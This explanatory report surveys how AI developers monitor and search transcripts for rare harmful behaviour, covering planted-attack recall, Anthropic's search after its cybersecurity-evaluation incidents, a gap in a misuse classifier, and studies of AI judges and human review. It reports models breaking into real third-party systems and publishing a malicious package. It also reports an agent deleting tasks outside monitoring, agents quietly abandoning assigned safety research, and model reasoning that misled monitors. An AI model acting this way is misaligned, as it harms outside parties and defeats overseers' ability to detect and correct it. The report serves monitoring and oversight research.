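| The filter keeps it | 40% | 18 |
| A researcher reads it | 80% | 15 |
| The researcher recognises and escalates it | 70% | 10 |

A developer with these results could truthfully report that its monitor catches 91% of attacks, even though nine out of ten attacks led to no action. Anthropic's actual rates may be much better or worse.

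GovAI wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection. This monitoring happens after the agent acts, so an attack may have done its damage by the time a researcher recognises it. According to the two commentators, Anthropic's August report largely met the first request by giving sampling rates and partly met the second by testing the filter. Neither commentator mentions a figure for how often researchers recognised and escalated an attack.

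A company could measure end-to-end recall with few planted attacks. Two a week would take up at most 4% of 50 weekly readings and produce 104 results after a year, enough to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. The results would give a much less precise estimate of the researchers' hit rate, because with the shares in the table only about 15 of the attacks would reach them. To measure the hit rate well, the company would have to put further planted attacks straight into the reading queue, without telling the researchers which ones they were. The laboratory experiments suggest that this could also make the researchers more willing to report real attacks of a similar kind.

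GovAI's last request, that planted attacks resemble real ones, is the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic had found no serious sabotage in real use by February, so its testers had no genuine examples to copy. Editing real sessions by hand keeps the surrounding work realistic, but it takes effort, which may explain why Anthropic had only five such sessions. Testers also still have to imagine what sabotage would look like, and if the monitor's instructions reflect similar ideas, recall will be higher on planted attacks than on real ones.

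## Searching old AI transcripts after an incident

Routine monitoring covers only the sessions and harms that someone thought to include. When a developer learns of a new kind of harm, it has to search its stored transcripts to find out whether that harm has happened before. The searchers know roughly what they are looking for, but not how many cases there are.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

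### The July search and the transcripts it missed

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model must find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but some of the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

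Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July. It covered 141,006 test runs, and by the next day staff had found three incidents:

- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
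- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Reports from victims would not have revealed them. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent carries out the search, because it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff came across in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR.

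The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. The model later broke into a third party's machine.

The July search was meant to cover the runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because people were wrong about which machines were online, so those beliefs were an unreliable way to choose which runs to search. Once the first three incidents were found, every run in the same firm's exercises was worth checking, whatever its supposed settings. The fourth incident happened in one of those exercises.

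### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from training environments, *subagents* (helpers that a main agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

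The prevalence of known serious incidents was therefore 4 ÷ 481,000,000, or about one in 120 million. That is 12,000 times rarer than harm in the earlier example of a million AI outputs. The first stage raised prevalence 52-fold, but only to one in 2.3 million among the transcripts Claude reviewed.

The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on what a search includes. The July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Adding hundreds of millions of transcripts from settings where break-ins were unlikely lowered the rate to one in 120 million, but did not reduce the risk in hacking tests. The lower figure also leaves out milder cases and any serious ones the search missed.

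People could not have done Claude's part of the work. Spending ten seconds on each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript alone would take more than five hours. Even at one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 working years to review 9.2 million transcripts.

Claude's review also had to produce very few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check. To leave them only 100, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 92,000. At that rate, in the bell-curve model, a reviewer with a d′ of 4 would catch only about 40% of incidents, even though that d′ is well above the 3.1 that the better ranker needed in the earlier example. Anthropic's description of the search doesn't give the number of transcripts that people read, so outsiders can't judge how the search balanced false alarms against misses.

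### What finding the same incidents again shows

Finding all four incidents again is a useful check, because a program that skipped files, or instructions that described the wrong behaviour, would probably have missed at least one. It also shows that all four contained the simple signs used in the first stage.

Finding four out of four incidents is weak evidence about recall, because the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 100%. If recall were 40%, the collection would contain about ten incidents, six of them still unknown. Counting seven runs instead of four incidents adds little evidence, because four of those runs were attempts at the same exercise that ended in attacks on the same company.

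The known incidents may also be easier to find than the unknown ones, since they are known only because earlier scans detected them. They would be even easier to find if staff wrote the instructions for the wider search with them in mind.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. They use

estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) ÷ number in both.

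Here the earlier scans and the wider search found the same four incidents, so the formula gives a total of (4 × 4) ÷ 4 = 4, which suggests that none remain to be found. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. Suppose there were ten incidents, four of them obvious and six of a kind that an AI reviewer tends to dismiss. Both searches could find the same four, and the formula would still give a total of four.

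Planted cases would be better evidence. If Anthropic edited 35 varied incidents into ordinary transcripts and the search found all of them, the lower end of the interval for recall would rise from 40% to 90%, at least for incidents like the planted ones. Randomly sampling the 472 million unflagged transcripts is impractical, because ruling out even four more incidents with 95% confidence would require checking about 250 million transcripts and finding no incidents.

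In the same assessment, Anthropic says its staff could not check every output from the AI graders it used to analyse the models' behaviour. It advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader than about comparisons between conditions. Similar caution seems sensible for the finding of no further serious incidents, which also relies on an AI reviewer's absolute judgements.

### Three places to lose an incident

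A search can miss an incident because nobody included the transcript, the ranker gave it a low score, or a reviewer misjudged it. Each of these failures ends with the same report that nothing more turned up, but they need different tests and repairs.

| Failure | How it could happen in this search | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript never included | The July search left out a set of runs with internet access | Compare the transcripts searched with a separate record of all runs |
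| Incident scored low | The transcript shows no public address, so the first stage drops it | Plant incidents that lack the usual signs |
| Incident reviewed but misjudged | The reviewer accepts that the outside system was part of the exercise | Give the reviewer planted incidents with misleading explanations |

Improving the ranker doesn't help find transcripts that were left out of the search. To identify those, a company needs a list of runs that doesn't depend on the search, such as computing bills or the records of the firms that run its tests. In August, assembling transcripts for METR happened to serve this purpose, because staff had to go through the records again for a different reason.

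To test coverage, a company would have to stage a harmless imitation of an incident in a test environment and check whether its transcript reached the search collection. Finding known incidents again can't test this, because staff already know where those transcripts are. Planting edited transcripts directly in the collection can't test it either.

Even the wider search, which included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, may not have covered all of them. The four incidents also exclude one that UK AISI reported on 4 August from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately. A company searching its own records would miss such a case if the outside tester kept the transcripts.

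Low scores for harmful transcripts are probably a smaller problem in a search for break-ins than in a search for sabotage. An attack on an outside system nearly always needs an address, so the first stage can search for one. An agent that quietly weakened a colleague's code could work entirely inside the company and never use an outside address. The same first stage would discard that transcript, so its success with break-ins isn't evidence of how well it would find sabotage.

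A company can also learn from near misses, which are more common than serious incidents. Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of models it had not yet released. In runs that used its own sandbox tools, which are meant to seal a test off from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find models making use of various configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This result is more informative than finding nothing, because it shows that the monitors can detect at least some relevant behaviour and gives engineers specific faults to fix.

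### Reviewers who believe the model's account

A transcript often includes the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a harmful plan, but it can also misdescribe the situation. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on three of the incidents. The monitors would have missed one because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

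A ranker that relies on a model's own explanation can share the model's error. A second reviewer who is persuaded by the same misleading explanation adds nothing, which weakens the usual argument for having several checks. Missed incidents are also likely to have something in common, so running the same monitor on more transcripts would not find them.

People can also rely too heavily on a model's statements about what it believes. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Its staff based this partly on the models' repeated statements that the systems they were attacking were simulated. By September, after a longer analysis, the company had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should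 not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements alone.

One experiment suggests that the context kept Mythos 5 from recognizing fairly clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers took the tool outputs the model had received during the incident and showed each one to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

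Reviewing fragments separately can miss harm that is visible only when someone reads several steps together. A sensible compromise would be to score each transcript twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it, and rank it by the higher score. A misleading explanation then couldn't lower a transcript's place in the queue, but reasoning that reveals a harmful plan could still raise it. This would produce more false alarms, because a harmless transcript would have two chances to look suspicious.

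Records that the model did not write are another safeguard. A network log shows which machines an agent contacted, whatever the agent believed about them. In its July report, Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs and transcripts more thoroughly. The wider search also started from addresses rather than explanations, which may have helped it find all four incidents even though Claude did the reviewing. The specific instructions may have helped too, since a reviewer asked whether an agent reached a real system has less reason to accept the agent's word than one asked whether the agent meant harm.

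### Conversations that no classifier had scored

Three weeks after the July search, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards against people misusing its models. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. It also uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

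A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. The classifier's results would have shown no flags from these platforms, just as if nobody had asked for anything harmful. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the platforms as a possible source of risk, so nobody had a reason to ask why the flags were missing.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in every message people had sent during the period.

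| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | no reading reported |
| From *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses as well as legitimate ones. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

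Staff read the smallest share of transcripts from red-teaming, where a malicious person's requests would look like part of the job. The risk report acknowledges that someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff sampled 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and found none concerning. That result is consistent with up to 34 concerning transcripts among the 378, even if the readers recognised every case they saw. Staff could have read all 378 with modest extra work.

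The search also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the relevant transcripts, and reading the 62 others it flagged can't show which ones it missed. It scored what people wrote, so it could have missed a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. It could also have missed a project spread over several short conversations if no single conversation contained an alarming request.

A blog post about the same document, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), gives the same totals but describes the 133 million as conversations, not exchanges. The difference affects any estimate of prevalence, because one conversation can contain many exchanges. The post recommends regularly sending known harmful test inputs through each filter. A daily test message on the contractor platforms could have exposed the fault within about a day instead of eleven months, if someone had treated a missing flag as an alarm.

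The post also describes a coverage gap in a project that people were actively watching. Several Claude agents were working on a safety research task and shared a notebook. One wrote there that it would stop looking for new techniques because it thought the work amounted to evading safety monitoring, and others did the same. The automatic scoring system did not cover the notebook, and its scores continued to look normal. Three days later, someone wondered why progress was slow and found the agents' decision in the notebook.

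After an incident, a developer can build a better ranker and run it on old transcripts, but only if the developer kept them. In another incident that the post describes, an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of tasks, and staff could not determine why because the logs were missing. Transcripts are therefore worth keeping even if nobody currently plans to review them, although storing users' private conversations for longer increases the harm that a leak could do.

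Anthropic wrote that finding the contractor gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is reasonable because the omission of one set of records from the list is evidence of how carefully people made it.

### The outside investigation

Nearly all of the evidence on these searches comes from Anthropic, which ran them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

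As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents, though it has published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR, but they worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A longer METR investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research appeared on 5 November, but it is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

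In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its past evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The update does not describe the scan's coverage or recall, so this result is weaker evidence than one from a search tested on known cases.

METR's access to transcripts beyond the incident period could help it check what Anthropic's own search missed, which is hardest to determine from that search alone. Its investigators could list test runs from network and computing records, without using the company's list, and check how many were among the 481 million transcripts. They could also have people read some of the transcripts that Claude reviewed and dismissed, after removing the models' reasoning.

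## Automated judges compared with full human reading of AI outputs

When an AI judge makes the last check in a search, nobody knows how many targets it wrongly dismissed. To measure its recall, people have to read every output or a random sample of them, including those the judge dismissed. To collect 100 targets, they must read about 1,000 outputs if one in ten is a target, and about a million if one in 10,000 is. The studies that compare AI judges with full human reading therefore deal with common problems, such as mishandled coffee orders and badly designed tests.

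### An ordering agent and its judge

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. It searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. The agent was in real use, but a test program generated the conversations in the study, each with five to nine customer messages. A language model judged every conversation, and an analyst read the conversations in full, including the agent's actions in the ordering system.

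In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns of problems that each recurred across several conversations, and the automated check caught two (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch, of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none (interval 0% to 14%). Judging by the run numbers, the second batch includes the conversations from the first, yet the check flagged nothing in it. The two catches therefore probably came from the judge's log of low scores, not from the final pass-or-fail result.

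The way the pass-or-fail result was decided explains most of the failure. The judge scored whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service, and it could add a note about a suspected bug. But the result did not depend on the scores or the notes. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule.

The judge wrote a bug note on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of the 114 conversations received their low score under brand tone. None of the notes changed a result. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check failed 121, but always because the agent had not replied.

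### Problems that span several messages

Zhang and colleagues sorted 30 confirmed patterns by type. Half concerned the state of the order, safeguards, recovery from a misunderstanding or safety, none of which had a category on the form. Many of these problems are visible only when messages are compared with each other. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before it places the order. A judge that looks only at the tone of the last reply may miss a failure to do so.

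The judge did better on problems within a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues rate its detection of these as "medium" and of most multi-message problems as low or very low, but they don't give recall figures for each type. The evidence that the final check ignored the judge is much stronger than the evidence about which problems the judge could detect.

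They argue that the judge's notes usually identified the defects and that the system then discarded the notes. This is plausible, but nobody matched the notes to the confirmed defects. Two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and between them marked 16 (20%) as defective. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. If the two sets of conversations are similar, at most about a third of those with notes were ones that either annotator would mark as defective. Reading every conversation with a note would beat random reading only if those conversations included more than 57% of the defective ones.

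Even a careful reader can miss many defects, as the same 80 conversations show. One annotator marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked, which brings the known total to 15. The second annotator found at most nine of these, or 60%. These defects were far more common than most harms, and no machine had influenced what the annotators read. A single analyst found the 23 defects in the larger batch, so the true number was probably higher.

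The result of zero out of 23 depends on how one company connected its software, and another developer's judge might do much better. The test program also overrepresented awkward cases, such as cancellations and complicated diets, which tend to produce the problems the check missed. Zhang and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold elsewhere, but not the exact percentages. Developers can easily look for the same faults in other systems by planting a known defect and checking whether the judge detects it, whether the form has a category for it and whether the low score changes what people read.

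### How researchers build a transcript scanner

A *scanner* is a program that looks for a particular pattern in transcripts, the records of AI systems' work. It may search for fixed words, or give a language model the transcript and a question. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs and UK AISI, lets researchers write scanners and run them on large collections of transcripts. Docent is a transcript analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce. Other researchers used it on a collection of 21,730 agent runs, with yes-or-no questions in six categories, and discovered that one agent had access to leaked test data.

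Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a standard procedure:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the records in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some transcripts and note what happens in them.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Write the scanner and refine it on small batches.
6. Compare its answers with human labels.
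7. Use the results to flag cases or for statistical analysis.

In one example, AI models did unexpectedly badly on hacking exercises. Some transcripts showed models refusing parts of the task, so the researchers searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used different words. They then asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. At first the language model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they had to make its role clearer in the prompt.

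Scout prompts the model to explain its answer and cite the messages it relies on. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and a citation lets a person check quickly.

For the comparison with human labels, they advise sampling transcripts from every category, including ones the scanner did not flag. Ideally, labelers should not see the scanner's answers. If the question is subjective, such as whether a transcript is harmful, several people should label each transcript.

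The refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts. The F1 score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and since neither part can exceed 100%, a score of 0.998 means that both were at least 99.6%. One researcher supplied the labels. The paper is also unclear about which model it tested, since it names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4.

Despite the high score, the definition of refusal was incomplete. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up by claiming the exercise was impossible, so they widened the definition to include this and ran the scanner again. A scanner can agree almost perfectly with human labels and still miss a whole kind of case if both rely on a definition that omits it.

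### Scanners that look for flawed tests

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used Inspect Scout for a harder task than recognising refusals. Their scanners read transcripts of AI agents taking standard tests and looked for four flaws that could make the scores misleading. People graded up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, and the researchers weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection.

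| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 scanner, recall / precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner, recall / precision | Flag from either, recall / precision | Flawed transcripts people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach the answer | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% | 75% / 37% | 62 |
| Answer format is unclear | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% | 61% / 30% | 20 |
| Agent can guess the answer | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% | 93% / 58% | 19 |
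| Tools do not work | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% | 78% / 15% | 10 |

The recall figures are uncertain because people confirmed so few flaws. For broken tools, the 95% interval for recall runs from 45% to 100% when a flag from either scanner counts.

Weighting lowered the GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated recall for unclear answer formats from 70% to 25%. The scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts with this problem, but each one it missed represented about seven times as many transcripts, on average, as each one it caught. A developer who labels mostly flagged transcripts and forgets the weights could overestimate recall almost threefold.

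The graders could also see what the scanners had written, which may have influenced them. If a grader wrongly accepted a scanner's decision not to flag a transcript, the miss would go unrecorded and recall would look too high. The study's closest equivalent to full human reading is the earlier set of transcripts, which people graded without using the scanners. For the first flaw, they graded 298 of 299 transcripts and found the flaw in 32. The two scanners caught 53% and 47% of these, or 62% together, even though the researchers had developed and tuned them on the same transcripts.

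Many false alarms came from missing context. In one test, installing software is part of the task, but the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing software as a broken tool. In another, a customer-service agent tells a simulated customer which order contains a tablet, and the same scanner treated this as a leaked answer. Sonnet 4.6, given the same instructions, judged both cases correctly. On broken tools, two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other much more than GPT-5.4 agreed with Sonnet 4.6. A second model is therefore likely to catch more of the first model's mistakes than a repeat run would.

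The scanners still found problems that random reading would probably have missed. In one transcript, an agent assigned to fix a bug found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Mohl and colleagues report that their reviewers could hardly have found some of the issues without help. Unaided reading is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a scanner, and some apparent false alarms may be real flaws that people overlooked.

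### Reviewing items in the order of a model's verdicts

People can also use a judge's verdicts to decide which items in a collection to check first. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, did this with two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. They checked 275 items from the first dataset and 100 from the second by hand, and about 42% of the translations in each group were wrong.

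Brunello and colleagues then had a language model judge every translation as "yes" (correct), "no" (wrong) or "?" (unsure or ambiguous), and propose a new translation unless the verdict was "yes". A simulated reviewer checked garbled output first, then the "?" items, the "no" items and the "yes" items. The "?" items came before the "no" items because the reviewer was checking the model's proposals, which were wrong more often when the model had been unsure. They plotted the share of correct items in the whole dataset against the share reviewed, much like a gain curve.

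| Share of items to review for 90% accuracy | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original translations with the model's corrections, ordered by verdict | 20% | 5% |

Much of the drop from 76% to 5% in the share of MALLS items needing review came from the model's corrections rather than from ordering. Reviewing 5% of the items can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, so to reach 90%, at least 85% must have been correct before the reviewer started, compared with 58% in the original. From 85%, a reviewer working in random order would reach 90% after a third of the items. Ordering therefore still made a large difference, reducing the share to review from at most 33% to 5%.

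The simulated reviewer fixed every error it saw. About half of each dataset received a "yes", and more than 97% of those items were correct, so a real reviewer working through a long run of them would probably miss some of the errors.

Ranking items by the model's verdict would save much less work if errors were rare. The best model rejected about 3% of the correct translations in FOLIO. At that rate, with one error in 10,000 items, it would reject about 300 correct items for each real error. Automatic corrections would be even riskier. On a third dataset, which contained 213 correct translations, the models' changes made up to 5% of them wrong. A team reviewing AI transcripts can still rank them by verdict, but it wouldn't benefit from automatic corrections, because rewriting the record of a harmful act doesn't undo the act.

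### Searching for rare correct answers

Sometimes the rare outputs are the ones people want. AI systems can propose thousands of solutions to a hard mathematical problem, but very few may be correct, and only an expert can confirm them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a method that discards as many wrong solutions as possible while limiting the share of correct ones it throws away.

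A language model divides a solution into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. A validator then classifies each possible error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one error. The method discards solutions whose score reaches a threshold and sends the rest to an expert.

The approach assumes that checking a specific claim of an error is easier than finding an error. The alternative in the comparison below asks the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole solution and uses the share that reject it. Each method was allowed to discard at most 5% of the correct solutions.

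| Set of problems | Wrong solutions discarded, 16 verdicts on the whole | Wrong solutions discarded, error by error | Reduction in wrong solutions left for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 52% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 50% |
| First Proof, research level | 36% | 58% | 34% |

The average reduction is 46%, and training the validator raised it to 57%. What this saves depends on the share of solutions that are correct, *p*:

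solutions read per correct one = 1 + [(1 − *p*) × share of wrong ones kept] ÷ [*p* × share of correct ones kept].

Based on the Putnam figures, if 1% of solutions are correct, an expert has to read about 65 solutions for each correct one when the judge gives a verdict on the whole solution, and about 32 when it uses the error-by-error method. If one in 10,000 is correct, the expert has to read about 3,100 even with that method.

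Nie and colleagues calculated these savings from error rates and did not time any experts. In the main comparison, they also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure performance, so a threshold chosen in advance might discard more than the allowed 5% of correct solutions. When they allowed no correct solutions to be discarded, the untrained method could not discard any wrong Putnam solutions, though the trained one could discard 86%.

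They also used the method, with stronger models, to look for mistakes in 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found an error in each, which experts later confirmed, though the main conclusions still held after correction. This is closer to a search for harm, but Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the method raised or how many errors it missed.

### When the rare items are harmful

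If the software overlooks an error in a wrong solution, the solution goes to an expert, who loses some time but can still reject it. In the transcript search, the same mistake goes uncaught because the software puts the harmful transcript in the tail, which nobody reads.

Suppose the method worked as well on harmful outputs as on wrong Putnam solutions, and a developer applied it to a million outputs, 100 of them harmful. At the same threshold, it would flag 70 of the harmful outputs and about 50,000 harmless ones. The threshold was meant to keep 95% of the correct Putnam solutions, which were the rare items in that setting. Here the rare items are the harmful outputs, so that 95% rate would not apply to them. To catch 95% of them, the developer would have to lower the threshold, which in the bell-curve model would flag about 30% of the harmless outputs, or 300,000.

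Even that works only if the model first proposes the right problem. If it never flags a particular act as possibly harmful, the validator has nothing to check, and changing the threshold won't help. On Hard2Verify, the untrained method reached this limit with about 15% of wrong solutions still getting through.

Searching for harmful outputs also differs from searching for proofs because finding one harmful output doesn't make up for missing another. One correct proof settles a problem, however many others the software discarded, and if it discards them all, the AI system can usually produce more. Someone searching for proofs can therefore do well without knowing the software's recall.

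Both searches need known examples of the rare items to set the threshold. Mathematicians have plenty of correct solutions to old problems. If the method kept all of about 60 such solutions, that would show with 95% confidence that it loses no more than 5% of similar ones. A team looking for sabotage would need about 60 realistic cases and would have to catch them all. Anthropic's February test of its supervisor model used five attacks hidden in real sessions.

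## How well people check AI outputs with machine help

The most direct test of machine-ranked review would take a collection of AI outputs in which few are harmful, randomly assign people to read them either in order of a machine's score or in random order, and count the harmful outputs each group found in the same time. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though one may exist outside the recent computer science literature. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, UK AISI still lists a closely related problem for study, which is how to reduce the biases that arise when human auditors watch a stream of data that is nearly all fine.

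*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the closest test of ranking, simulated review without human reviewers. It used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. Of the two rankings tested, one used only the risk of error, and the other multiplied that risk by the error's severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it.

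Both rankings filled nearly the whole queue with wrong answers. The risk ranking selected about 43 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, and the other ranking selected about 102. But the second ranking left more of the severe errors unread, including every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. That makes it a poor choice for harmful outputs, which a reviewer has to find and report whether or not they are easy to fix. The simulation can't show how many errors a human reviewer would recognise.

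### Critics for AI-written code

In 2024, OpenAI tested a different kind of help by training a critic, a model that writes comments on problems in AI-written code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The critic was meant to address a weakness in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people rate outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that would get high ratings. If the raters miss bugs in code, the model can earn high ratings for faulty code.

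OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* tested a critic model that comments on code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to a person's in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A second reviewer preferred comments written with the critic's help to those of an unaided person more than 60% of the time.

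In these tests, adding a person to the critic improved precision but not recall. That is useful when bugs are common. When harm is rare, most of a critic's claims will be false, and people may dismiss the true ones too, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some faulty training environments. McAleese and colleagues did not test cases where harm is rare.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", and it identified hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks did not involve code. A machine can evidently find outputs worth rechecking among those that people have already approved.

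Later studies of AI reviewers found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the human ones, but their points were correct less often. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models criticise correct code too often, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse.

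AI reviewers also seem poor at judging how serious a problem is, which a ranker has to do. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, ran four AI reviewing systems on 48 papers about AI safety. On accepted papers, most of the systems marked 25–55% of their concerns as decisive. Jin counted all of these as mistakes, assuming that an accepted paper has no decisive flaw. Acceptance decisions are sometimes wrong, but probably not often enough to explain so many decisive concerns.

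The errors can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the work. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), language models underrated code written by people and were more likely to overrate code written by language models. A ranker with this bias would rank faulty AI-written code too low, so more of it would end up in the tail.

### Advice that people follow too often

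*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of people checking AI behaviour. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, deceptive AI answers and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. People worked either alone or with one of two kinds of help. In the first, an Anthropic Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the second, a Google Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The figures below use the most common answer among three people.

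| | No help | Candidate answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct where the Sonnet model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Correct where the Gemini model was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Correct on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

People corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with split questions. They missed more of the agents' unsafe plans and wrongly flagged fewer of the safe ones, as would happen if they required stronger evidence before flagging a plan.

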